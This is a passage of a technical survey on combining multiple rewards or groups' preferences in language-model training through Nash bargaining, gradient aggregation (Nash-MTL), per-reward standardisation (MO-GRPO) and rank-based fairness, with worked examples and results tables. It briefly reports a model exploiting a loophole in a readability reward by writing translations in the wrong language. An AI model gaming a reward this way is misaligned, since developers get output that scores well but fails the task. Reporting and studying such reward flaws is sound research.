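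For the general proof, let uᵢ* be person i's expected utility under the Nash lottery and uᵢ′ their expected utility under any other lottery.

1. Shifting a little probability from the Nash lottery to the other one changes the sum of the logarithms in proportion to the total of (uᵢ′ − uᵢ*) / uᵢ* over all n people. At the maximum this total can't be positive, so the ratios uᵢ′ / uᵢ* add up to at most n.
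2. Suppose a coalition of s people could gain by taking its share, s/n, and spending it on the other lottery. Then (s/n) × uᵢ′ would be at least uᵢ* for every member and more for one of them. Each member's ratio would be at least n/s, and one would be larger.
3. The members' s ratios alone would then add up to more than n. Nobody else's ratio is negative, so this contradicts step 1.

A coalition may have a single member, so the core also guarantees each person at least 1/n of the utility of their favourite outcome. Zhong and colleagues mention this benefit of Nash bargaining in the first version of their paper, where they measure gains from each group's lowest reward. The strength of the guarantee depends on where zero is set. With two groups and a best possible reward of 10, each group is guaranteed at least 5. If a developer first adds 10 to every reward, each group is guaranteed at least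 10 out of 20, which the added constant provides even if the group's original reward was 0.

Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on small artificial trees with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. As they made the agents' preferences more concentrated, no coalition could do better alone than under the Nash lottery. Coalitions could do much better than the statement with the highest total utility. They could also do better than a uniform lottery, by a growing amount as preferences became more concentrated. The experiment confirmed a theorem on made-up preferences and did not test whether people would like the statements.

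The number of possible statements is an obstacle, since three choices at each of 50 steps give about 7 × 10²³. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens from a shorter list. The lottery is then in the core relative to the statements that remain. But they prove that its Nash welfare can be arbitrarily far below the best possible, because the shorter list may leave out a statement that everybody likes.

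These probabilities are also a doubtful measure of how much a person agrees with a statement. If each token has a probability of one half, a statement of ten tokens has a probability of about one in a thousand and one of 20 tokens about one in a million, though a person might agree with both equally. Scale invariance doesn't correct this, because it covers multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same number, and here the factor differs between statements. Blair and Larson compared a related score with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model saw more of each person's written opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low. Unlike the utilities in the Nash lottery, that score averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length.

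The core's fairness holds only before the draw. In the three-person example, a third of the draws produce a statement that two of the three people value at nothing, so it does not represent a consensus. For cases that need one statement, Blair and Larson therefore switch to the minimum rule and search for a statement that is as likely as possible under the least satisfied person's model. With Llama 3.1 8B, their best search method reached an average *perplexity* of 2.87 for the least satisfied person, where lower is better, against 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples. The search directly optimises this measure, so it should have some advantage.

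The product could also have been used here. For one statement, the product of the people's probabilities ranks statements exactly as the sum of their log-probabilities does. We can call this rule Nash welfare if we take the probability as the utility, or a plain sum if we take its logarithm.

### Learning from repeated choices

Ahmed and Ghasemi study a system that chooses again and again for the same users, like the workplace playlist mentioned earlier. In each round it tries two options, and every user reports which one they prefer. Researchers call this problem a *dueling bandit*. Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that each user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time, and they define the user's utility for an option as

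2 × P(the user prefers this option to their favourite).

The favourite scores 1, because it would win half the time against itself. An option that always loses to the favourite scores 0. This fixes the zero point, so adding a constant to an underlying reward doesn't change the scores. But the scores still depend on how noisy people's choices are. If a user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an option one point below the favourite scores 0.54. If the user chose three times as consistently, the same option would be three points below and score 0.09.

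Treating users fairly makes learning slower. Ahmed and Ghasemi measure *regret*, which here means the total Nash welfare lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. With ordinary dueling bandits, regret can grow as slowly as log T. With K options and D users, they prove that any method must in the worst case lose at least a constant times

T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3).

Running the system eight times as long multiplies this loss by four, whereas a loss proportional to log T would grow by about 30% between 1,000 and 8,000 rounds. The loss grows this quickly because the system can learn an option's score for a user only by comparing it with that user's favourite. Everyone else may hate that favourite, and if even one user's score is zero, the product is zero for as long as the comparison lasts.

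Their two algorithms match this growth in T, up to logarithmic factors. One finds each user's favourite, spends a fixed number of rounds comparing the other options with it, and then commits to a policy. The other keeps exploring at a falling rate, which costs more computation but lets it recover from early mistakes. They simulated ten users and ten options with random preferences and added up each user's utility over all rounds:

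| Rule | Average user | Worst-off user |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product, explore then commit | 110,179 | 70,546 |
| Sum | **113,472** | 47,101 |
| Favourite of a randomly chosen user | 100,076 | **73,568** |

Maximizing the product left the worst-off user about 50% better off than maximizing the sum did, and the average user only 3% worse off. The random dictator's lottery, which picks a user at random and plays their favourite, protected the worst-off user slightly better but reduced the average user's welfare much more. When half or more of the users shared a favourite, the sum increasingly served the majority, while the Nash algorithms kept inequality low.

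Ahmed and Ghasemi report that Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan showed in 2022 that, among common fairness objectives for reinforcement learning with several agents, only Nash welfare satisfies all of a set of natural axioms. The other objectives included the minimum and the *generalised Gini* rule, a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to the agent with the least reward. Both depend on the units of each agent's reward, so the result is most persuasive when the rewards have no common unit.

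### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Welfare rules can also guide developers before training, when they decide whom to ask for preferences. Human labels are expensive, so developers may let a language model guess some people's choices from their profiles, and the guesses will be more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats accurate labels as a resource to divide among people. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels representing their preferences, and human labels count as error-free.

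Their method buys human labels one at a time. The value of the next label for person i is roughly

expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where wᵢ is a priority weight, Uᵢ is the person's current utility, and ε is a fixed constant. Setting ρ = 1 maximises the weighted average, ρ = 0 gives Nash welfare, and lower values favour the people whom the labels represent worst. Other language models estimate the errors, since the true labels are unknown in advance. Ding and colleagues prove that always buying the most valuable label maximises the estimated welfare exactly.

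Nash welfare would change little here. A model that always predicted 50% would have a squared error of 0.25, so even a person whose labels it couldn't predict at all would have a utility of 0.75. With ε at 0.5, as in the experiments, that person's labels would count 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times as much as those of someone with a utility of almost 1. At ρ = −5, the ratio is 1.2⁶, or about 3. Ding and colleagues compared ρ = 1 with ρ = −5 in their main experiments and didn't use the Nash setting. Scale invariance would also help little, because everyone's utility is based on prediction error in the same unit.

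In one test at ρ = −5, with double weight on a designated group, 20% of the comparisons had human labels and a model guessed the rest. A policy trained on this mixture predicted preferences much better than one trained on guesses alone, closing 75–86% of the gap to a policy trained entirely on true labels. However, the preferences came from synthetic role-play data, so the "human" labels weren't choices by real people.

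### Groups that misreport their preferences

All these methods work best if people report their preferences honestly, but a group can sometimes gain by misreporting them. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees assume honest feedback. They report that Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 that groups can gain by misreporting under several methods of learning from groups, including the cautious welfare rule described above. Kleine Buening and colleagues also analysed the trade-off between honest feedback and high welfare.

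A small change to the opening example shows how a group could manipulate the Nash product. Y is now worth 0.7 to both groups, while X stays at (1, 0), Z at (0, 1) and the disagreement point d at (0, 0). If both groups are honest, the rule always gives Y. Suppose the first group's annotators pretend that Y is worth only 0.4 to them, by choosing X over Y more often than they honestly would and Y over Z less often. The rule is then applied to Y at (0.4, 0.7), and it gives X one time in six to offset the apparent imbalance. The first group's true reward rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and the second group's falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

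With scale invariance, a group gains nothing by exaggerating all its preferences by the same factor. But a fixed constant breaks that invariance, so in the 2026 version of Zhong and colleagues' method, a group could gain influence if its annotators made their choices look more consistent than they are.

Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for their influence. Each labeller states how they would divide 100% among several answers, and the system combines these opinions into one. The proposal sets each labeller's cost so that an honest report is always their best choice, provided they care only about the cost and about how far the combined opinion is from their own. A company could build this cost into the pay of hired annotators, but imposing it on groups of users would be much harder, because they give feedback for free and can stop.

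## Can the bargaining be done over training gradients?

Training changes a model through many small updates, so developers can apply Nash's rule to each update instead of to the finished policy. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea as Nash-MTL, a method for *multi-task learning*, where one model learns several tasks at once.

The method works with *gradients*. The gradient of a reward is an arrow in the space of the model's parameters. It points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Adding the gradients of several rewards is the same as training on their sum, so a gradient ten times as long as another largely determines the direction of the update.

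Write gᵢ for the gradient of reward i and Δ for the update. The bargaining problem at each step then has three parts:

- The feasible options are all updates up to a fixed length.
- The disagreement point is no update, which gains nothing for any reward.
- The gain for reward i is the inner product gᵢ·Δ, which is roughly how much a small update raises that reward.

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Multiplying a reward by three triples its gain from every update, so ranking the updates by the product of the rewards' gains gives the same order. The direction of the update therefore doesn't depend on a learned reward's zero point or unit, both of which are arbitrary.

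### Solving for the update

The best update maximises log(g₁·Δ) + … + log(gₙ·Δ), and we can find it in four steps.

1. Every gain grows in proportion to the length of Δ, so the best update has the full permitted length.
2. The slope of the total with respect to Δ is g₁/(g₁·Δ) + … + gₙ/(gₙ·Δ). At the best update this slope must point the same way as Δ, since otherwise turning Δ slightly towards it would raise the total.
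3. So Δ is a weighted sum of the gradients, α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ, and each weight αᵢ is proportional to 1/(gᵢ·Δ). The overall size of the weights only affects the length of the update, which the learning rate controls anyway, so we can set αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ).
4. Substituting the weighted sum for Δ gives, for every reward i,

αᵢ × (α₁ gᵢ·g₁ + … + αₙ gᵢ·gₙ) = 1.

The inner products of all pairs of gradients form a table called the *Gram matrix*, Q. The condition is then αᵢ(Qα)ᵢ = 1, which means each weight times the matching entry of Qα equals one.

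The same equation appears in finance. If Q holds the covariances between assets, αᵢ(Qα)ᵢ is the amount asset i contributes to the variance of a portfolio. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) therefore computes the weights with methods investors use to spread risk evenly. Replacing the 1 with a different positive number for each reward gives the weighted Nash product, with those numbers as the exponents.

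Take two gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 10. Their inner product is 0, so the conditions are α₁² × 1 = 1 and α₂² × 100 = 1. The weights are 1 and 0.1, and both gradients contribute an arrow of length 1 to the update. Here are the gains from an update of length 1 under three rules:

| Rule | Gain in first reward | Gain in second reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gains | 0.10 | **9.95** | 0.99 |
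| Smallest gain | **0.995** | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Product of the gains | 0.71 | 7.07 | **5.00** |

An update that maximises the sum of the rewards moves almost entirely along the longer gradient, while one that maximises the smallest gain moves almost entirely along the shorter one. The older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the second rule, and Navon and colleagues note its bias towards tasks with small gradients. The Nash update increases each reward by 71% of the most that an update of the same length could.

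With two rewards, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. The scaling makes the problem symmetric, so scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality are enough to determine the answer. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies these three axioms, so it gives the same update. The disputed fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters only with three or more rewards.

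With more rewards, the angles between the gradients also affect the weights. A reward's weight rises if the other gradients oppose it and falls if they support it. Listing a reward twice still increases its influence. If two rewards have gradients at right angles and the first reward is listed twice, its gradient gets a combined weight of 1.41 instead of 1. Navon and colleagues' proof excludes such duplicates because it assumes that no gradient is a combination of the others. Zhao proves that a unique set of positive weights exists whenever some update improves every reward, even with duplicates.

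### A fair step is not a fair final policy

For smooth objectives, exact gradients and a suitable step size, Zhao proves that each update improves every objective and that training approaches a *Pareto stationary* point. At such a point some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no direction improves every reward at once. Every Pareto optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) explains that the converse needs conditions such as convexity, which large neural networks generally don't meet. Training can therefore stop at a poor compromise even when a distant parameter setting would be better on every reward.

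Hu and colleagues also prove that any method converges at this rate if its update is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer Nash's way of dividing the gains.

The final policy also depends on where training starts, because each step takes the current model as its disagreement point. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first reward is highest at (0, 0) and the second at (10, 0), and each falls by 1 per unit of distance from its maximum. The Pareto optimal models lie on the line segment between these two points.

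Each small Nash-MTL step moves the model closer to both places by the same amount, so the difference between its two distances never changes. A model that starts at (10, 7.5) is 12.5 from the first place and 7.5 from the second, and it ends up 7.5 from the first and 2.5 from the second. A model that starts at (0, 7.5) ends up 2.5 from the first and 7.5 from the second. In both cases the initial five-point advantage is unchanged, as can also happen when the disagreement point is the reference policy's reward.

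Reshaping the rewards can change the result of Nash bargaining over final rewards without changing the steps. If each reward fell with the *square* of the distance, the gradients would change in length but not in direction, and the model would take the same path. By contrast, a single Nash bargain over the final rewards, with d at the starting point (10, 7.5), would choose the point 7.5 from the first place under the original rewards and about 7.0 from it under the squared ones. This advantage applies only to reshaping a whole expected reward. Squashing the score of each response changes the average in a way that can change the gradient's direction.

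### Early results and computing cost

Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on chemistry, vision and robotics. In the chemistry test, one model predicted 11 properties of molecules. On average, it did 178% worse than separate models for each property when trained on the plain sum of the losses, and 62% worse with Nash-MTL. Adding the *logarithms* of the losses, which also ignores their units, brought the figure down to 78%, so most of the improvement didn't require bargaining between gradients. In a test with ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, against 49% for a basic shared model and 90% for separate models.

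Nash-MTL needs a separate backward pass through the network for each reward, whereas a summed reward needs only one. *FAMO* (2023), which presents a less demanding method, points out that memory and time both grow with the number of tasks when a method stores every gradient, while a plain average needs only one gradient. For a language model with seven billion parameters, a gradient stored at two bytes per number takes 14 gigabytes, so three rewards need 42 gigabytes. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls gradient balancing of this kind too resource-intensive to be practical at that scale. Solving for the weights adds little computation when there are three rewards, because the Gram matrix then has only nine entries.

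In the robot test, a training episode took 40.7 seconds with Nash-MTL and 7.3 seconds with the basic shared model. Recomputing the weights only once every 100 steps cut Nash-MTL's time to 7.9 seconds but lowered its success rate from 91% to 87%. Between recalculations, the old weights may no longer suit the current gradients, so an update can lower one of the rewards. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025), which proposes a rival bargaining method, found that Nash-MTL was slower than the fastest version of that method, even with this shortcut. The relative overhead may be smaller for language models, since all the rewards can share the same sampled responses.

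### Nash-MTL on language models

Lu and Jiang, whose mathematics experiments were mentioned in the first section, tried Nash-MTL on small language models. They compared it with eight other existing methods and their own method, COVER. Some methods adjust the weights on the rewards, and others, including Nash-MTL and MGDA, work with a gradient for each reward. COVER raises a reward's weight when that reward's correlation with the training signal gets too weak.

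They say that an objective suffers *interference* if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the usual noise, while another objective improves. In the mathematics experiments, with their rewards for correct, clear and short answers, they ran every method with a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, and then again with GRPO. The number of methods that showed interference was:

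| Model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | at least 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Every method showed interference on at least one model, though PAMA barely learned anything. Nash-MTL showed it on both Qwen2.5 models under both algorithms. On the instruction-tuned model under REINFORCE++, accuracy with every method except PAMA peaked at 53–58% and then fell to 38–46%, below the starting 48%. Answers shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

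This is more than a sign of unstable training. The Qwen2.5 base model finished at 36% accuracy when trained on a plain sum of the three rewards, compared with 54% when trained on accuracy alone.

The proof that every Nash-MTL step improves every reward doesn't cover this decline, because it needs exact gradients and a carefully chosen step size, while Lu and Jiang used a fixed learning rate and estimated gradients from batches of 32 prompts. Their reward for short answers also became stricter during training as answers got shorter, because it compared each answer with the average length of all earlier ones. A bargain that is fair at each step can't prevent the decline, because it doesn't take into account how accurate the model used to be.

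The gradients also rarely conflicted. Lu and Jiang found that the angles between them were mostly 90 degrees or less and approached 90 degrees as training went on. When gradients are at right angles, Nash-MTL only rescales them to equal length. And since all the rewards ran from 0 to 1, Nash-MTL, which ignores the rewards' units, had smaller differences in scale to correct than it would with learned rewards on unrelated scales.

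A second test, on following instructions, shows how little a fair division of each step says about the final rewards. The "helpfulness" reward here was just a word count that levelled off at 150 words. The last column multiplies the three average rewards, with zero as the disagreement point:

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
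| COVER | 0.73 | **0.71** | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| MGDA | **1.00** | 0.54 | 0.96 | **0.52** |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.41 |

Nash-MTL maximises a product at every step, yet it finished with the lowest product of these four. The difference from the plain sum is not reliable, because Nash-MTL's helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.31 across three runs, compared with 0.03 for the sum. That variation also matters to a developer who can do only one run.

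The experiments were small, with 300 mathematics problems for training and 100 for testing, and the runs on models with seven or eight billion parameters didn't include Nash-MTL. On the Qwen2.5 base model, COVER did somewhat better than the plain sum, cutting the fall in accuracy from 15 to 10 points in its best setting. But accuracy had 74% of the total weight in that setting, so the developer had in effect already decided that accuracy mattered most.

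### Bargaining over the final losses

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026) keeps one disagreement point for the whole bargain instead of resetting it at every step. Its optimizer divides the model's parameters into blocks and assigns each block to one loss. In the first phase, it updates each block to reduce only that block's loss, until training approximately reaches a non-cooperative equilibrium. The losses at that point become the disagreement levels dᵢ. In the second phase, it updates all the parameters jointly to maximise the product of the improvements, dᵢ − lossᵢ.

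This is a Nash bargaining problem over the final losses, but the optimizer solves a softened version of it. All the improvements are zero when the second phase begins, so their logarithms would be undefined. Foglia and colleagues therefore replace each improvement with a smooth function that is always positive. In their experiments, this function gives an improvement of 0.1 about 3.2 times the weight of an improvement of 1, compared with ten times under the exact Nash product. The softening also has a fixed width in units of loss, so changing a loss's unit can change the result. With the softening, a loss may also end up above its disagreement level.

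The approach suits models whose parts belong naturally to different objectives. In the main test, three sub-networks, each covering one region of space, approximated the solution of an equation from fluid dynamics. The new optimizer had a total error of 1.15, against 1.22 for the next-best optimizer. The gap was much larger at smaller learning rates, but the new optimizer's first phase always used a step size of 0.1, which gave it a head start. The comparison didn't include Nash-MTL, and no run used a different disagreement point, so we can't tell how much the equilibrium contributed. Foglia and colleagues also tested the optimizer on an image generator, but not on a language model, where it is unclear which parameters would belong to the safety objective.

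### Letting a reward fall for the sake of the others

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that it is a mistake to require every reward to improve at every step. Training can get stuck at a stationary point when reaching a better compromise would require one reward to fall for a while. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, ignores part of that fall if the other rewards gain enough.

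For each token and each reward, the method estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the token turned out than expected. It then adds the advantages using the developer's weights. But if a token is bad for one reward and the weighted total for the others is positive, the method shrinks the penalty. A setting called the temperature controls how sharply the penalty shrinks.

This method is a weighted sum that discounts some of the losses, so it depends on the rewards' units. Although it is described in terms of negotiation and consensus, it is not a Nash bargaining solution, because it doesn't multiply gains and has no disagreement point below which a reward may not fall.

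Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and a token has an advantage of 0.3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. A plain weighted sum gives −1.35, so training makes the token less likely. At a temperature of 0.05, which gave the best average in Tan and colleagues' tests, the method multiplies the harmlessness penalty by about 0.005. The total becomes +0.14, so training makes the token more likely. Tan and colleagues prove that this discount fades as the possible gains for the other rewards run out, but they concede that in practice it might stay active for a long time.

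In their experiments, this leniency did no visible harm to safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a judge model gave its responses an average of 7.49 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for a method based on MGDA and 6.49 for one that puts the desired rewards into the prompt. The lenient method beat both on each quality, with 9.28 for harmlessness against 8.87 and 8.56. There could still be a few dangerous answers despite a high average over test prompts, and the comparison didn't include Nash-MTL or any other rule that maximises a product.

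## Can both the unit and the zero be made irrelevant?

Both the unit and the zero become irrelevant if a rule measures each reward against other options instead of against a fixed number. Arrow's theorem implies that two policies' own scores are not enough to do this, so something must replace the disagreement point d. Existing methods use the other responses sampled for the same prompt, the whole set of available policies, or a probability distribution over the options, and the result depends on the replacement.

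### Standardising each reward before adding

The method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group of sampled responses before adding, instead of standardising the total as GRPO does:

training signal = (R₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + (Rₙ − meanₙ)/sdₙ,

where meanᵢ and sdᵢ are the average and standard deviation of reward i across the group.

If a reward changes from R to aR + b, with a > 0, its mean becomes a × mean + b and its standard deviation becomes a × sd. Subtracting the mean cancels b, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so training doesn't change. Each prompt has its own group, so this holds even if a and b differ between prompts. Ichihara and colleagues prove that plain GRPO lacks this property, because rescaling one reward can reverse how GRPO ranks two responses.

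They also show that n uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√n with the training signal. With two rewards, each correlation is 0.71, even if one reward varies much more than the other. Listing one of the two twice still gives it more influence, raising its correlation to 0.89 and lowering the other's to 0.45.

MO-GRPO is still a weighted sum, in which each reward's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. Liang and colleagues call this implicit reward weighting and object to it in GDPO, a similar method from Liu and colleagues that standardises the totals again across the whole batch. Like any sum, MO-GRPO also lets a surplus on one reward offset a shortfall on another.

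In the translation experiments, a judge model compared each trained model's output with that of the same model before training. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Model and target language | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | **76.8%** |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | **88.8%** |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | **68.8%** |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | **68.1%** |
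| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | **71.7%** |

Much of the gap for Llama came from a loophole in the readability reward. After GRPO, 68.7% of the translations it was supposed to write in Chinese weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues penalised output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, so repairing the reward did nearly as much as standardising it.

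MO-GRPO can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. In a test with one reward for quality and another for matching a reference length, GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the final scores were 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right behaviour when rewards conflict and both matter, but a developer might have accepted some loss of length control for better answers.

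### What standardising throws away

On a prompt about cooking, every sampled response may be safe, so the safety scores differ only because of the reward model's errors. Standardising the scores magnifies those errors until they vary as much as the real differences in helpfulness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this problem for a single reward and finds that when rewards are noisy and closely spaced, training works better without dividing by the standard deviation. The division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were right-or-wrong.

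Standardising also erases deliberate weights, so multiplying a style reward by 0.01 before applying MO-GRPO has no effect on training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes something similar in ordinary GRPO, where a small bonus for each step an agent takes can provide most of the variation in reward within a group. As long as it does, reducing the bonus's coefficient doesn't change the update.

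The weights therefore have to be applied after standardising, as in GDPO. Ichihara and colleagues use equal weights and acknowledge that these may be wrong for objectives such as safety and style. Training can also favour an easy objective whatever the weights, so Liu and colleagues suggest counting the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. That threshold is a fixed score, so it has to change whenever the harder reward's unit or zero changes.

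### One bad response can reorder the others

Suppose a model writes three responses to a prompt that get the same scores as policies A, B and C in the running example. It then writes a fourth, D, which is useless and dangerous.

| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Signal without D | Signal with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | −0.05 | **1.72** |
| B | 6, 5 | **0.09** | 1.00 |
| C | 1, 8 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
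| D | 0, −20 | – | −2.76 |

Without D, standardising favours B, the compromise, and slightly discourages A. Adding D makes it favour A, the least safe of the original three, because D's very low safety score raises the standard deviation of safety from 2.4 to 11.0. A point of safety is then worth about a third of a point of helpfulness, down from 1.5 points. Under the Nash product with d at (0, 0), D would be ineligible and B would still win.

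*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) works out the limit for a single reward. As one score in a group of G goes to minus infinity, its standardised value approaches −√(G − 1) and every other value approaches 1/√(G − 1), so the standardised differences among the other responses vanish. In the example, the gap in standardised safety between A and C has already shrunk from 2.4 to 0.5.

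Measuring scores from an average that resists outliers and squashing large deviations reduces the influence of outliers. Adding a constant to the reward still has no effect. But the squashing starts at a fixed number of points from the average, so changing the reward's units changes the result unless that threshold is rescaled to match.

If all eight responses in a group are correct, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial failures with a reward of zero. By its formula, one added failure gives each correct response a signal of 0.33, and eight give 0.97, although the correct responses are unchanged.

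Taking the means and standard deviations from a fixed data set would prevent one sample from changing the weights. Ichihara and colleagues tried this, and it also stopped the model from exploiting the readability reward, with results only slightly below MO-GRPO's. They conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. But scores vary with the kind of text. Llama's readability averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media, so statistics from one source may not suit another.

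### Ranking a policy among all policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces scores with ranks. It describes a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. All possible policies then form a convex shape, and a policy's rank for a party is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the party likes less. Ranks depend only on which policies a party prefers, so they stay the same when its reward is rescaled or shifted, or when its expected rewards change in any other way that keeps their order.

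The mixtures of A, B and C form a triangle. Helpfulness is below B's 6 points in 5/9 of the triangle's area, so B's helpfulness rank is 56%. Safety is below B's 5 points in half of the area, so B's safety rank is 50%.

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if its rank is at least q for every party. Alamdari and colleagues look for the policy with the largest q. In the example, this policy uses B for 97% of prompts and C for the rest, and its rank is 53% under both rewards.

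They prove that some policy always reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every party, however many parties there are. Any flat cut through a convex shape's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a party likes less than the central one lie on one side of such a cut, so every party prefers the central policy to at least 1/e of all policies. The central policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, though, so the method searches for a better one. It tries a value of q, checks by linear programming whether any policy reaches it, and raises or lowers q accordingly.

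The *proportional veto core* is the set of policies that no coalition can block, so it protects coalitions as well as single parties. A coalition with 30% of the parties can block a policy if its members all prefer some set of alternatives to that policy, and the set makes up more than 70% of the volume. To find a policy in the core, the parties take turns deleting their least favourite 1/n of the total volume (very slightly less, so that something remains).

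In the example, helpfulness and safety can each veto the half of the triangle they rank lower, and together they can veto anything below the Pareto frontier. This leaves only mixtures of B with up to 5% C. With ten parties, the core guarantees a single party a rank of only 10%, compared with 37% under quantile fairness, but it gives larger coalitions more protection.

### What counts as all policies?

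A rank depends on which options fill the space. This table recalculates the fairest mix after adding a policy that the mix doesn't need:

| Available policies | Quantile-fair mix | Helpfulness, safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 97% B, 3% C | 5.9, 5.1 |
| The same, plus an exact copy of A | 75% B, 25% A | 7.0, 4.2 |
| The same three, plus gibberish at (−1000, 0) | 36% B, 64% C | 2.8, 6.9 |

Adding the copy of A increases the share of mixtures that are more helpful but less safe than B. That lowers B's rank for helpfulness and raises its rank for safety, so the rule compensates by moving towards A. The gibberish makes nearly every mixture useless, so even C, with a helpfulness of 1, ranks above about 99% of them. Helpfulness then has almost no influence until the rank for safety is as high as the rank for helpfulness.

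Both changes are realistic for a language model, because two wordings of the same answer are separate options and most possible strings of text are gibberish. If every string were an option and equal volumes counted equally, almost any usable policy would rank near 100% for everybody, and the differences between such policies would be too small to estimate. Alamdari and colleagues don't apply the method to language models, and they say it needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of parties, situations and actions.

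*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the veto core to written statements by replacing volume with probability. Each set of statements is weighted by the probability that a chosen language model would write one of them. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can veto the insult.

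But the choice of model can decide the outcome. Suppose people are evenly split between two statements. Only the first is in the core if the model generates it 51% of the time, and only the second is if that share drops to 49%. Chooi and colleagues say the model's distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

They also show that treating all options equally can fail. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 people like only 0, and one person likes only 1. A single number makes up none of the interval's length, so vetoes could eliminate both 0 and 1 and leave something that nobody likes. One remedy is to scale each person's utilities to the same total, then give more probability to options that give people more utility. This makes the unit irrelevant, but not the zero, because adding a constant to someone's utilities before scaling spreads that person's weight more evenly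 across the options.

In simulations, a language model played 100 voters, with one statement per voter. A veto rule given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements almost always picked a statement in the core for the full set. The Schulze method, a voting rule used by an earlier system for writing group statements, typically picked statements further from the core.

### Does the Nash product lack this invariance?

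The unit and the zero both become irrelevant if the rule first subtracts each party's worst feasible level, because that level changes along with the reward. In the example, the worst levels among A, B and C are 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. After subtraction, the products are 0 for A, 15 for B and 0 for C, and B keeps winning after any *affine* change, meaning a change from R to aR + b. Alamdari and colleagues write that rules such as Nash welfare aren't invariant to affine changes, which is true of raw rewards, since adding 10 to helpfulness changed the winner from B to C. Subtracting the worst levels is ordinary Nash bargaining with d at each party's worst outcome, and its weakness is that one terrible policy can move d.

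Their own experiments measure Nash welfare in just this way. In a simulated world, an inspector can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and each agent wants to prevent incidents at particular warehouses. A random factor multiplies each agent's penalties, so the agents' units are arbitrary. To score the resulting policies, Alamdari and colleagues rescale each agent's return so that its worst feasible value is 0 and its best is 1. Lower inequality (the Gini index) and higher Nash welfare (the geometric mean) are better:

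| Rule | Inequality, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Inequality, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Largest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Largest sum of ranks (Borda) | **0.02** | **0.54** | 0.10 | **0.68** |
| Quantile fairness | **0.02** | **0.54** | **0.06** | 0.65 |

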